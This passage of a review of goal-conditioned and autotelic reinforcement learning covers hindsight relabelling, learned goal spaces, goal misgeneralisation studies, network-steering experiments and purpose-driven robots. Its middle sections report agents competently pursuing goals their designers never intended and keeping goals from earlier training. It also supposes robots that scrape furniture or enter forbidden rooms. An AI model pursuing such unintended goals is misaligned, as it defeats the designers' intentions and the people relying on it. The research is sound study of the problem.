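| 4 | 12 cm | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, every step earns the same reward, so the robot can't learn which actions were better. It stores the four steps a second time with 12 cm as the goal, which makes the push a success, and the policy learns what to do when its goal input is 12 cm. As the robot pushes farther, it relabels steps with longer distances, eventually including 20 cm.

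The relabelled record is still accurate because the box would have slid the same way whatever the robot was aiming for. The learning algorithm has to be "off-policy", meaning it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. The robot also needs a way to tell which goal a situation satisfies, which is easy here because the goal is just the position of the box.

Relabelling is less helpful if the arm misses the box. The new goal is then the box's starting position, so the robot gets the highest possible reward without touching the box. In a harder task, where the robot had to lift the box to a point in the air, Andrychowicz and colleagues started half the attempts with the box already in the gripper. They later found that this was unnecessary if the target was sometimes on the table.

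The third task was to hit a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach. The learning algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. The best version replayed each step with four or eight goals that the robot reached later in the same attempt, and only this version mastered the sliding task.

They also tried a puzzle in which the agent flips switches one at a time to match a target pattern. The ordinary learner solved puzzles with up to 13 switches, which have 8,192 possible patterns. With relabelling, it solved puzzles with 50 switches, which have about a quadrillion.

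Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rewarding the robot for moving the box closer to the target, but the simple versions they tested failed on all three tasks, with or without relabelling. In some runs the robot learned not to touch the box, because pushing it in the wrong direction reduced the reward.

They then put the lifting policy on a physical robot, which succeeded in two of five attempts. After they retrained the policy with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in five out of five. Five attempts are too few to measure reliability, but they show that the skill could carry over from simulation. Researchers are still trying relabelling in new kinds of learner, as in *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026).

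Relabelling changed how the robot learned, but not which goals it tried to reach. In these experiments, the designers defined goals as positions of an object, and a program drew targets at random from an area they had set. The robot learned to reach these goals but could not add new kinds.

### Goals learned from camera images

In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) had a robot learn its goal space from images, since a robot with only a camera is not given an object's coordinates. Each goal is a picture of how the scene should look.

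Comparing pictures pixel by pixel gives a poor reward. Suppose a white puck covers 50 pixels on a black table. If the puck is in the wrong place, 50 pixels at the target are black when they should be white, and 50 elsewhere are white when they should be black. The total is 100 wrong pixels whether the puck is 5 cm or 50 cm from the target, so the robot gets no extra reward for moving it closer.

Nair and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The first network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the second rebuilds the image from the list. Training also keeps the lists close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that a list drawn at random usually describes a plausible scene. The method works like this:

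1. The robot moves at random and collects images. The simulated pushing task used 10,000 of them, and a simple reaching task used 100.
2. The autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild these images.
3. The robot draws a random list as an "imagined" goal and tries to bring about the scene it describes.
4. The reward is r = −‖z − z_g‖, where z is the list for the current image and z_g is the list for the goal. A shorter distance earns more.
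5. When the robot learns from its memory, half the goals are fresh imagined ones and half are scenes from later in the same attempt.
6. The autoencoder trains further on images from the robot's own practice, since a more skilled robot gets into situations that random movement never produced.

After training, a person can show the robot a photograph of the desired scene, and the encoder turns it into a goal.

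A physical arm learned to reach in about an hour, or 10,000 steps, and to push a puck in about 25,000 steps. Over 15 test pushes, the puck ended an average of 4.5 cm from its target, compared with 14.9 cm for hindsight replay. Both methods relabel goals, but to run hindsight replay on images, Nair and colleagues had to give it the pixel-by-pixel reward. The comparison therefore suggests that distances in the learned space make a more useful reward.

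The autoencoder keeps whatever helps it rebuild the picture, whether or not it matters to the task. Suppose its list has one number for the puck's position and another for the brightness of the room. A person took the goal photograph on a sunny morning, and it is now a dull afternoon. The puck is 3 units from its target and the brightness is 4 units off, so the distance to the goal is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A perfect push reduces this by only 1, to 4, whereas it would reduce it by 3 if the brightness matched. If success means getting within 1 unit of the goal, even a perfect push counts as a failure.

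The problem is worse for imagined goals, because the robot may spend its practice time trying to reach scenes that differ from the present one only in lighting. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that tries to change the colour of the sky.

Details that the robot can control may also mislead it. An arm usually fills more of the image than a puck does, so the robot might get most of its reward by copying the arm's pose in the photograph and ignoring the puck. Rolf and Asada's arm avoided this problem by keeping only the details that affected its reward, but an agent without an outside reward has no such filter. According to Colas and colleagues, an agent can instead learn a measure of similarity that covers only what it can control, or judge the distance between two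 scenes by how many steps it needs to get from one to the other.

### Goals put together from words

An autoencoder generates scenes like those it was trained on. Colas and colleagues note that agents that draw their goals from such a model stay within the range of what they have already encountered. For example, a robot that has only seen a puck on a table is unlikely to generate a goal in which the puck is on a shelf.

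Words make it easier for an agent to set goals beyond its experience, because it can recombine them. Suppose an agent knows three verbs, four colours and five objects. It could learn all twelve words from five sentences, such as "push the red cup" and "lift the blue box", and recombine them into 60 goals. A sentence also leaves out irrelevant detail, as "lift the blue box" does with the light and the position of the arm.

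Colas and colleagues describe an agent called IMAGINE that practises goals it has imagined. As it explores, it receives sentences describing what it has done, and from these it learns a reward function that computes whether its behaviour matches a sentence. It then recombines parts of the sentences it knows into new goals and practises them, using the reward function to decide when it has succeeded. Inventing goals improved both its exploration and its ability to carry out instructions it had not practised.

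An invented goal is useful practice only if old skills carry over to it. Teodorescu and colleagues give the example of picking up an apple and picking up a carrot, which take nearly the same movements if both are in the kitchen. Some invented goals, such as "open the carrot", are impossible, and the agent needs a sampling rule that soon stops selecting them. The learned reward function can also be wrong about a sentence that nobody has used to describe the agent's behaviour. The agent would then learn to do something else and record it as a success.

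Teodorescu and colleagues suggest studying such agents in text-based games. These games describe the world in sentences, which makes it easier to check a sentence against what has happened. In one such game, a player who has learned to find their way around can learn to grow plants, and then use the plants to work out the rules of genetics. They argue for this research but report no experiment. They expect difficulties because the number of possible goals is huge and an agent might see a complex one achieved only once.

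People can also influence a goal more easily when it is expressed in words. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, argue that an agent that decided entirely for itself what to do would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They propose that people teach such agents by influencing how the agents represent and choose goals, much as an adult joins in a child's play.

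### One distant goal

All these agents practise a wide range of goals, on the assumption that easy ones prepare them for hard ones. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, tested what happens without the easy ones. They gave an agent one observation of a difficult goal, such as a block lying in the left-hand bin, and made it pursue that goal in every attempt. It received no rewards, demonstrations or subgoals.

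Contrastive reinforcement learning trains two neural networks. One turns the current situation and an action into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a possible future situation. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score. To train the networks, the program picks a moment from memory and a situation that came later in the same attempt. It mixes that situation with ones that followed other moments, and adjusts the networks so that the situation that actually followed the chosen moment gets the highest score. Every later situation therefore serves as an example of a goal that the agent reached, as in hindsight relabelling.

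After training, the score approximates

log (chance of getting there after this action / chance of getting there in general)

If an action makes a situation four times as likely as usual, the score is about log 4, or 1.39. In training, the policy learns to choose actions with a high score for each of many goals drawn from memory, but when it acts, it always aims for the one that Liu and colleagues chose.

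The researchers expected this to fail because, until the agent reaches the goal, its score for the goal is a guess, and nothing in the method makes it explore. They tested the method on three tasks with a simulated arm and one maze, with five training runs on each. A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each arm task or 400,000 at the maze.

| Task | Average attempts before first success |
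|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Put a peg in a hole | 15,895 |

The agent did better than a version that also practised easy and medium goals chosen by people. Liu and colleagues also tested several other learning algorithms on the single hard goal, including one with hindsight relabelling and one with a detailed reward for progress. These rarely reached the goal, although a method that proposes its own subgoals had some success in the maze.

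In the arm tasks, the agent first learned to move its hand around, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up. Neither the designers nor the program had listed these steps, which an observer might call subgoals. The agent also did things along the way that had no obvious connection with the goal, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over. Different runs ended with different solutions. In one, the arm flicked the block over the wall of the bin, and in another it lifted the block and gently put it down.

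Liu and colleagues say they do not know why the method explores so well. The method stopped working when they replaced the two networks with a single one that took in the situation, the action and the goal together, so the way the agent represents situations seems to matter. It also did worse when the policy learned only about the final goal. When they gave an agent in a maze an impossible goal, it seemed to head towards the goal and got stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored. This suggests the method isn't a general substitute for curiosity.

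Liu and colleagues' results conflict in part with those of Andrychowicz and colleagues, whose robot learned faster when its attempts had varied targets, even if only one target mattered. Both groups found it useful to learn about many goals from the same experience, but they disagree about whether an agent should also act on many goals. They used different algorithms and tasks, so both could be right about their own cases. Liu and colleagues' agent is an odd case of acquiring goals, because a person fixed its only goal at the start. It instead acquired a set of skills, in a useful order, that nobody had planned.

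### Subgoals that serve a reward

An agent that already has a reward can also set itself subgoals. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) propose a way to do this that still takes the original reward into account. For each subtask, the agent learns an option (a multi-step course of action with a rule for when to stop) that solves it. The agent then learns to predict where the option leads and how much reward it yields along the way, and uses these predictions to plan.

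The first example is a grid with two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent starts in one room and receives a reward of +1 for reaching a target in the other. Part of the first room is a penalty field, where each step gives a reward of −1. The doorway is a natural subgoal because every route to the target passes through it. Earlier methods usually trained an agent to reach such a subgoal as fast as possible, which here means crossing the penalty field.

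A reward-respecting subtask instead counts all the ordinary rewards and penalties on the way. When the agent stops, it adds a stopping value:

z(s) = V(s) + (w̄ − w) × x(s)

- V(s) is the estimated value of the situation for the main task.
- x(s) is the strength of some feature, such as being in the doorway.
- w is how much that feature currently adds to the estimated value.
- w̄ is one of the highest amounts it ever adds.

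Suppose the feature is holding an umbrella, which has a value of 0 in dry weather and 5 in the rain. On a dry day, the agent practises fetching the umbrella as though its value were 5, so that it has the skill ready when it rains. A feature whose value never changes would be a poor subgoal, because the agent could learn that value once and never need to plan with the feature again.

The size of the bonus determines how much the agent will give up for a subgoal. Suppose the safe route to a doorway takes 12 steps and a short cut takes 8, with penalties of 1 on the third, fourth and fifth steps. The main task has no estimated value yet, and the discount factor is 0.99. The returns are then:

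| Bonus for stopping in the doorway | Safe route | Short cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −1.98 |
| 10 | 8.95 | 6.41 |
| 100 | 89.5 | 90.3 |

With a bonus of 100, arriving four steps sooner is worth more than avoiding the penalties. Sutton and colleagues saw the same trend in their own grid. With a bonus of 1 the agent went around the field, with 100 it took the shortest path, and with 10 its behaviour was in between. If the bonus is large enough, the agent pursues a subgoal almost for its own sake.

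Planning with the option that avoided the field was much faster than planning with single moves. The shortest-path option made planning slower than having no option, perhaps because the agent had to consider it in every situation but could rarely use it. Every version still found the best route. A badly chosen subgoal therefore wasted computation but did not change the main goal, since the planner could ignore it. Sutton and colleagues report that, in a larger grid with four rooms and some randomness, their options were much more likely to be useful than those from three other methods.

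They call this only a partial solution to the problem of finding subgoals. In the two-room example, they chose the doorway and the bonus themselves. The method also needs a main reward, so it can't help an agent that has no task.

An autotelic agent in the same grid might choose the doorway as a goal and reward itself for getting there. It would learn the short cut, because its goal does not include avoiding the penalties. A household robot that practised reaching the kitchen in this way might learn a route that scrapes the furniture, and would have to learn another once its owner objected. If the designers removed the +1 from the second room, the planner would have no reason to go to the doorway once it learned of the change, but the autotelic agent could carry on practising as before.

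## Maze agents that keep goals from earlier training

Agents that set their own goals can keep pursuing them after the outside reward changes, and agents trained only on a designer's reward can also end up pursuing something the reward no longer supports. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstration of the latter, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns the game's only reward, worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles.

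The CoinRun agent shows goal misgeneralisation, which means that in new situations an agent competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant the reward to teach. An agent that kept falling into pits on new levels would have lost its skill, which is a different problem. A wrongly written reward is different too, because it can let an agent score well while doing something nobody wanted. CoinRun's reward was correct, and the agent scored badly. In training, getting the coin and going right had always earned the same reward, so the agent couldn't tell the two goals apart. The robot that has only ever fetched the cup from one shelf is in the same position.

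An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Varying the coin's position during training largely fixes the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that far fewer agents ignored the coin when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them wherever they were placed.

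### Two stages of training

The CoinRun agents had one phase of training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on one goal and then another, and tried to predict from this history what the agents would pursue.

Each maze was an 8-by-8 grid with randomly placed walls and one coloured shape. The agent saw the maze as an image and could move up, down, left or right. Reaching the shape gave a reward of +1 and ended the attempt, and every other move gave a reward of −0.1. An agent that reached the shape on its sixth move scored 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The attempt also ended if the agent hadn't reached the shape after 200 moves.

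The shapes were crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings, and the colours were black, red and blue, which makes 12 objects. Training went as follows:

1. For each of the 12 objects, one agent trained for 3 million steps in mazes that contained only that object.
2. The researchers made eight copies of each of these agents and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue because the network receives red and blue through equivalent channels of the image, so the results would have mirrored those for red.

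This gave 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents, or 108 in all.

In the tests, each maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond), which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent made 100 attempts with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any. Training had never involved such a choice, so most tests had no right answer. The agents might have behaved erratically or gone to whichever object looked most like their latest goal.

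### Scoring the preferences

Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent using the Elo system, which also rates chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

An object that is 200 points ahead of another should win 76% of the time. If A is 200 points ahead of B, and B is 200 ahead of C, then A should beat C 91% of the time. If the agent instead chose A and C equally often, no set of scores would fit its choices. "Reaching nothing" also counts as a competitor, with a score of 0, so the agent is more likely to reach nothing than to reach an object with a negative score.

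To check whether scores like these describe the agents, the researchers divided each agent's 276 pairs into four groups. They fitted the scores to three groups, used them to predict the fourth, and repeated this for each group. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the agent more often reached the object with the higher score. This average covers nearly 300 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, and excludes near-ties, where the difference was under 10 percentage points.

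A random guess would be right half the time, so each agent behaved roughly as though it ranked all the objects. The 90% figure measures how consistent the agents were, not how often they chose their training goal or how many individual attempts the scores could predict.

### What carried over

The researchers scored single features, such as being red, by averaging the scores of all the objects that had them. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The agent trained on red crosses, for example, strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But the one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Of all the features, crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

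In an earlier experiment with the opposite result, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where the red line was in the way. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze and concluded that the agents preferred colour because they had learned to detect the goal through one colour channel of the image. Which feature an agent follows therefore seems to depend on details of the image and the network.

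The agents kept goals from the first stage of training. An agent that had learned to reach blue diamonds, and then red crosses, still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and it also valued crosses. This makes sense because the second-stage mazes contained no blue diamonds, so an attraction to them never lowered the agent's reward. Across the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in agents whose first goal had a different feature in its place.

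When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training made the agent value that feature more, and the agent learned less about the new goal's other features. For example, an agent that had learned to reach another red object before training on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Some of these agents went straight to the new goal from the start of the second stage, so they had little left to learn.

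As a result, order mattered when the goals shared a feature. An agent was often much less likely to value crosses if they came second than if they came first. When the goals had nothing in common, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young call their prediction method latent policy gradients. The real network has 4.8 million parameters. The method replaces it with a simple imaginary agent that has ten hidden ("latent") numbers, and simulates how training would change them. These numbers determine a value for each of the four colours and six shapes. The value of an object, v, is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The chance that the agent reaches the object, when there is nothing else to reach, is

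p = e^v / (1 + e^v)

In each stage, the method raises the value of the goal in small steps that increase the simulated agent's success. It also gives a bonus for randomness, weighted by τ, because the real agents sometimes failed. With this bonus, the value stops rising at v = 1/τ. The best fit to the real agents had τ = 0.698, so a fully trained goal has a value of 1.43 and the agent reaches it 81% of the time. The next stage starts from the values the last one produced.

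A table of similarities, also fitted to the real agents, determines how each gain is shared out. This is part of it:

| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.52 | −0.41 | 0.45 |
| Cross | −0.41 | 8.88 | −1.46 |
| Ring | 0.45 | −1.46 | 6.14 |

The numbers on the diagonal measure how quickly an agent learns to value a feature. A negative number off the diagonal means training on one feature lowers how much the agent values the other.

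Suppose all values start at 0 and the goal is a red cross. Each feature's value then changes in proportion to the sum of its entries for red and for cross. That sum is 4.52 − 0.41 = 4.11 for red and 8.88 − 0.41 = 8.47 for cross, so red accounts for about a third of the goal's final value of 1.43 and cross for about two thirds. The sum for the ring is 0.45 − 1.46 = −1.01, so the ring loses a little value.

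Doing the same for an agent that trains on red rings, and then for one that goes on to red crosses, gives these values (rounded):

| | Red cross only | Red ring only | Red ring, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Cross | 0.97 | −0.23 | 0.47 |
| Ring | −0.11 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Red cross (whole object) | 1.43 | 0.38 | 1.43 |
| Red ring (whole object) | 0.35 | 1.43 | 1.69 |

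The agent in the last column starts its second stage with a red cross already worth 0.38. Training has to add only 1.05, and it stops once the goal reaches 1.43. The cross shape ends up with half the value it has for the agent in the first column, and red ends up with twice as much. The ring loses very little. This agent's latest training was on red crosses, yet the method predicts that it would still choose a red ring over a red cross about 56% of the time. (The fitted method starts the hidden numbers below zero, which changes the sizes but not the pattern.)

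Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

Brown and Young measured the fit by how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, where 0 would be perfect:

| Method of prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Treat all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 |
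| Use only the last stage | 0.204 |
| Use all stages but ignore their order | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Best possible if colour and shape values simply add up | 0.125 |

The method uses 57 fitted constants to cover all 298 agents. It also worked on two-stage agents when its constants were fitted only to one-stage agents, with an error of 0.185, about half that of treating all outcomes as equally likely. When only attempts that reached an object are counted, it identified the preferred object in 79% of clear cases.

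The comparison shows that the whole history matters, since using only the last stage is much worse, but it is weaker evidence that order matters, since ignoring the order barely increases the error. Brown and Young acknowledge that order effects are a small part of the total and that their method may not fully capture them.

### When a wrong goal survives

In the two-stage experiment, agents kept their old goals because nothing in the second stage penalised them. In other cases, training penalises a wrong goal, but only rarely. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved two theorems about such cases in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their main example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a wrong goal that usually works. They call a maze "distinguishing" if pursuing the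 wrong goal there can reduce the agent's reward.

Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average return is within 0.02 of the best. A mouse that always runs to the corner matches the best policy in 99% of the mazes and falls short by at most 1 in the rest. Its average return is therefore within 0.01 of the best, and training may stop there. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the mouse could fail every time.

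The first theorem generalises this. If the share of distinguishing mazes is no larger than the permitted shortfall, some policy that training could accept will pursue the wrong goal after the mazes change. The theorem doesn't show that training will find this policy. Whether it does depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

The second theorem concerns a different training objective, minimax expected regret. Regret is the best return an agent could get in a maze minus the return it gets. An adversary chooses the mazes where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to keep that regret low. The corner-running mouse has high regret whenever the cheese isn't in the corner, so the adversary would keep giving it those mazes.

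An agent that sees the whole maze could in principle act optimally in every maze, so the lowest achievable regret is 0. If training gets within 0.02 of that, the agent's regret is at most 0.02 even in the mazes where its regret is highest. Its average return is therefore within 0.02 of the best possible on any mix of these mazes it meets later.

This guarantee needs several things to be true:

- The adversary can produce distinguishing mazes.
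- The reward is correct in those mazes.
- Training really does get close to the lowest regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how well practical methods approach this ideal. They used three kinds of maze and varied the share of distinguishing mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training on random mazes, agents kept the corner goal until about 10% of the mazes were distinguishing. In a second task, where the wrong goal was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough to prevent it. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

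The regret-based methods start from the same random mazes but keep and replay those with high regret. All of them learned to find the cheese when it was away from the corner in only 1% of the mazes. The most advanced version also edited the mazes and used an exact calculation of the best possible return. It worked in all three tasks at every tested share above zero.

A designer often can't calculate the best possible return and has to estimate it. In the third task, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, but it could wrongly learn to collect keys for their own sake. Most of the training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while those that distinguished between the two goals had 10 keys and 3 chests. The practical methods estimated the best return from the highest score so far in each maze. High scores rarely happened by chance in mazes with few chests, so the estimates were poor, and the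 maze-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

### Looking for the goal inside the network

So far, the evidence for these goals comes from behaviour. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked inside one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It had learned in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five area. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards that corner.

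They first examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two. Three distances, such as the distance from the choice point to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for path length, so seeing the cheese nearby seemed to attract the agent.

About halfway through, the network has turned each image into 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each 16 by 16. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 whose high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used these 11 channels, they replaced the channels' values in 200 mazes with values from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the choice point in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in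 the same place.

The researchers also changed just one of 32,768 values, in one of the channels. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the value's position. This control was only partial, and weaker for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese steered the agent more reliably, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

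These channels may record where the cheese is rather than a goal of reaching it. A person who believes the cheese has moved will also walk somewhere else without changing goals. The experiment can't fully separate these two explanations, but it does show that the rest of the network turns the marked position into movement towards it. If a goal is defined as an outcome that an agent acts to bring about, this is reasonable evidence that the network represents one. It seems to have at least two, because the agent was still drawn to the corner.

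Different parts of an agent can also learn different goals. The CoinRun agents had a policy and a "critic", which estimates the value of each situation during training. Langosco and colleagues let an agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the policy kept moving the agent right in all 114 trials. Seeing the coin did not noticeably raise the critic's estimates.

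A follow-up to the cheese study, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, summarises a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town. Its agent had learned to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. In a maze without locks, it could go straight to any of them but still took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every value in one layer made it take the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key 52% of the time.

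The same channels in this network responded to every target, at different strengths. The values around a target were strongly negative until the agent collected it, then rose to nearly zero. Adding a constant may therefore work by making the start of the game resemble a later stage, when the blue key is gone. The large changes push the network outside its normal range, so they may not work through the mechanism it normally uses to choose a target. Setting the values in some areas to zero gives better evidence, because zero is within the normal range. The agent then avoided those areas and went for the remaining target.

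Similar experiments on other agents have had mixed results. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), changing an agent's internal activity altered its plan and its behaviour over whole attempts. However, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* notes that the task in that study offered no way to give the agent a different goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a less successful attempt with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model. The researchers could read information about the agent's situation from its internal activity, but changing one layer did not easily redirect the agent, perhaps because that information was spread over many layers.

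### The limits of toy mazes

Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one learning algorithm and one type of network, so chance may have affected individual agents. They argue that the many similar combinations of goals partly make up for this. They trained the agents in at most two stages. They hope the work will eventually help explain language models, which are trained in many more stages, but they have not tested whether it does. Longer training might weaken the early goals.

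The method assumes that an object's value is the sum of separate values for its colour and shape. This suits objects built from those two features, but many goals don't divide up this way. For example, when a person wants a lid for a particular pot, the value of a lid depends on whether it fits that pot.

In a maze, researchers can also list the possible goals and test every pair. Langosco and colleagues could change the wall to check whether their agent's goal was to reach it or to keep moving right. The designers of a household robot could run similar tests, but only for the goals they had thought of.

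## Robots that are told a purpose and choose what to practise

A robot trained with rewards can learn goals that nobody intended, but people can also give it a goal more directly, by demonstrating or saying what they want.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a given reward, whereas the inverse method looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), most versions repeat two steps. Typically, the program finds the best policy for its current guess at the reward, then adjusts the guess so that the expert's behaviour scores better than that policy. Inferring the reward is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose a person carries cups from the kitchen to the table by the shortest route, which passes beside a rug.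 A reward for cups on the table explains this, but so does one that also penalises stepping on the rug, and even a reward of 0 for everything, which makes all routes equally good. Real demonstrations also contain mistakes, and the expert may care about things the robot doesn't measure, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. One attraction of the method, described by Ng and Russell in 2000 and repeated in this review, is that a reward is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy. Engineers have used inferred rewards to guide self-driving vehicles in surroundings where nobody had given a demonstration.

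A vision-language-action model is a goal-conditioned policy whose goal input is a sentence, such as the instruction "put the cube into the bowl". *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes the design these models share. A network already trained on pictures and text turns the camera images and the instruction into lists of numbers, which the system uses to predict the robot's movements. Engineers usually train the system on recordings of people operating a robot, each labelled with an instruction. It learns to copy the recorded movements, so this training needs no reward.

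### Following the words or the scene

Instructions may affect a robot's behaviour less than they seem to. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that never received instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that a model could usually tell the task from the picture alone.

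In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models by separating the requested object from its usual place. They first swapped it with another object and kept the instruction the same. Five models almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's old place. The sixth, π0.5, reached the requested object in 42 of 200 attempts.

They then left the objects where they were and asked for a different one. Three models still went to the place used in the scene's original task. The other three, including π0.5, mostly went to wherever the newly requested object had been during training. These three did respond to the instruction, but they used it to choose a familiar place rather than an object.

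The instruction affects π0.5's movements by two routes. One goes through the image, where the word "butter" picks out the part of the picture containing the butter. The other goes directly from the words to the movements. Excluding successes that could have been coincidences, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. This fell to 0 when Zhang and colleagues blocked the route through the image, and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route instead. When every object was in its usual place, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts.

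π0.5 could locate the butter, but it usually moved the arm elsewhere because of a stronger habit. Zhang and colleagues strengthened the image route and suppressed the direct one, without retraining the model. This raised its success rate on tasks with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%.

The CoinRun agent had a similar problem. During the robot's training, "the butter" and "the place where the butter usually is" led to the same movements, so the robot could not learn the difference from the recordings. A robot that is told its goal in words may still not pursue it when the scene changes.

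### Purposes, missions and goals

An instruction usually covers one task, but people often want something more general, such as fruit sorted into separate containers in any kitchen, whatever the fruit. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, call this a purpose and distinguish it from a goal, which is a particular state in a particular place. The goal might be bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one kitchen, and apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another.

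This framework is intended for robots that explore by themselves. Such a robot may practise useless skills, and it may also do harm, for example by searching somebody's bag, breaking something fragile or entering a forbidden room. Giving the robot a purpose could help with both problems without anyone having to list every goal.

The robot's internal version of a purpose is either a need or a mission. A designer builds in a need, such as keeping the battery charged, and the robot acquires a mission from a user. The mission may not match what the user wanted, or the robot may fail to find goals that fulfil the mission where it is working.

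### Turning a purpose into drives

Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, use language models to produce the missions. They could have let a vision-language-action model control the whole robot, but such a model has no explicit record of its goals for people to inspect or adjust. In their system, the language models only set up the robot's motives:

1. The user states a purpose in speech or text and can add a picture of the intended result. A separate model describes the picture in words.
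2. A language model restates the purpose and asks about anything unclear. The user decides when the restatement is right. If the purpose is beyond the robot's abilities, the model replies that it is impossible.
3. Another language model divides the purpose into missions. Each is a state to reach, with a weight for its priority.
4. A third writes a drive function for each mission, as a line of computer code. The drive should be zero only when the robot has fulfilled the mission, and should grow as the situation moves away from it, much as hunger does in the simulated animals.
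5. The robot acts to lower its drives. It still has to discover which situations in its surroundings do this, store them as goals, and learn the skills to reach them.

One purpose was to put a red apple on the right side of a tabletop and a green one on the left. In the table below, x and y are positions, and the middle of the tabletop is at x = 0.5. The gripper value is 1 when the gripper holds something.

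| Mission | Weight | Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Red apple in hand | 0.2 | \|gripper − 1\| + distance from hand to red apple in x and in y |
| Red apple on the right | 0.4 | max(0, 0.5 − x of red apple) |
| Green apple in hand | 0.6 | \|gripper − 1\| + distance from hand to green apple in x and in y |
| Green apple on the left | 0.8 | max(0, x of green apple − 0.5) |

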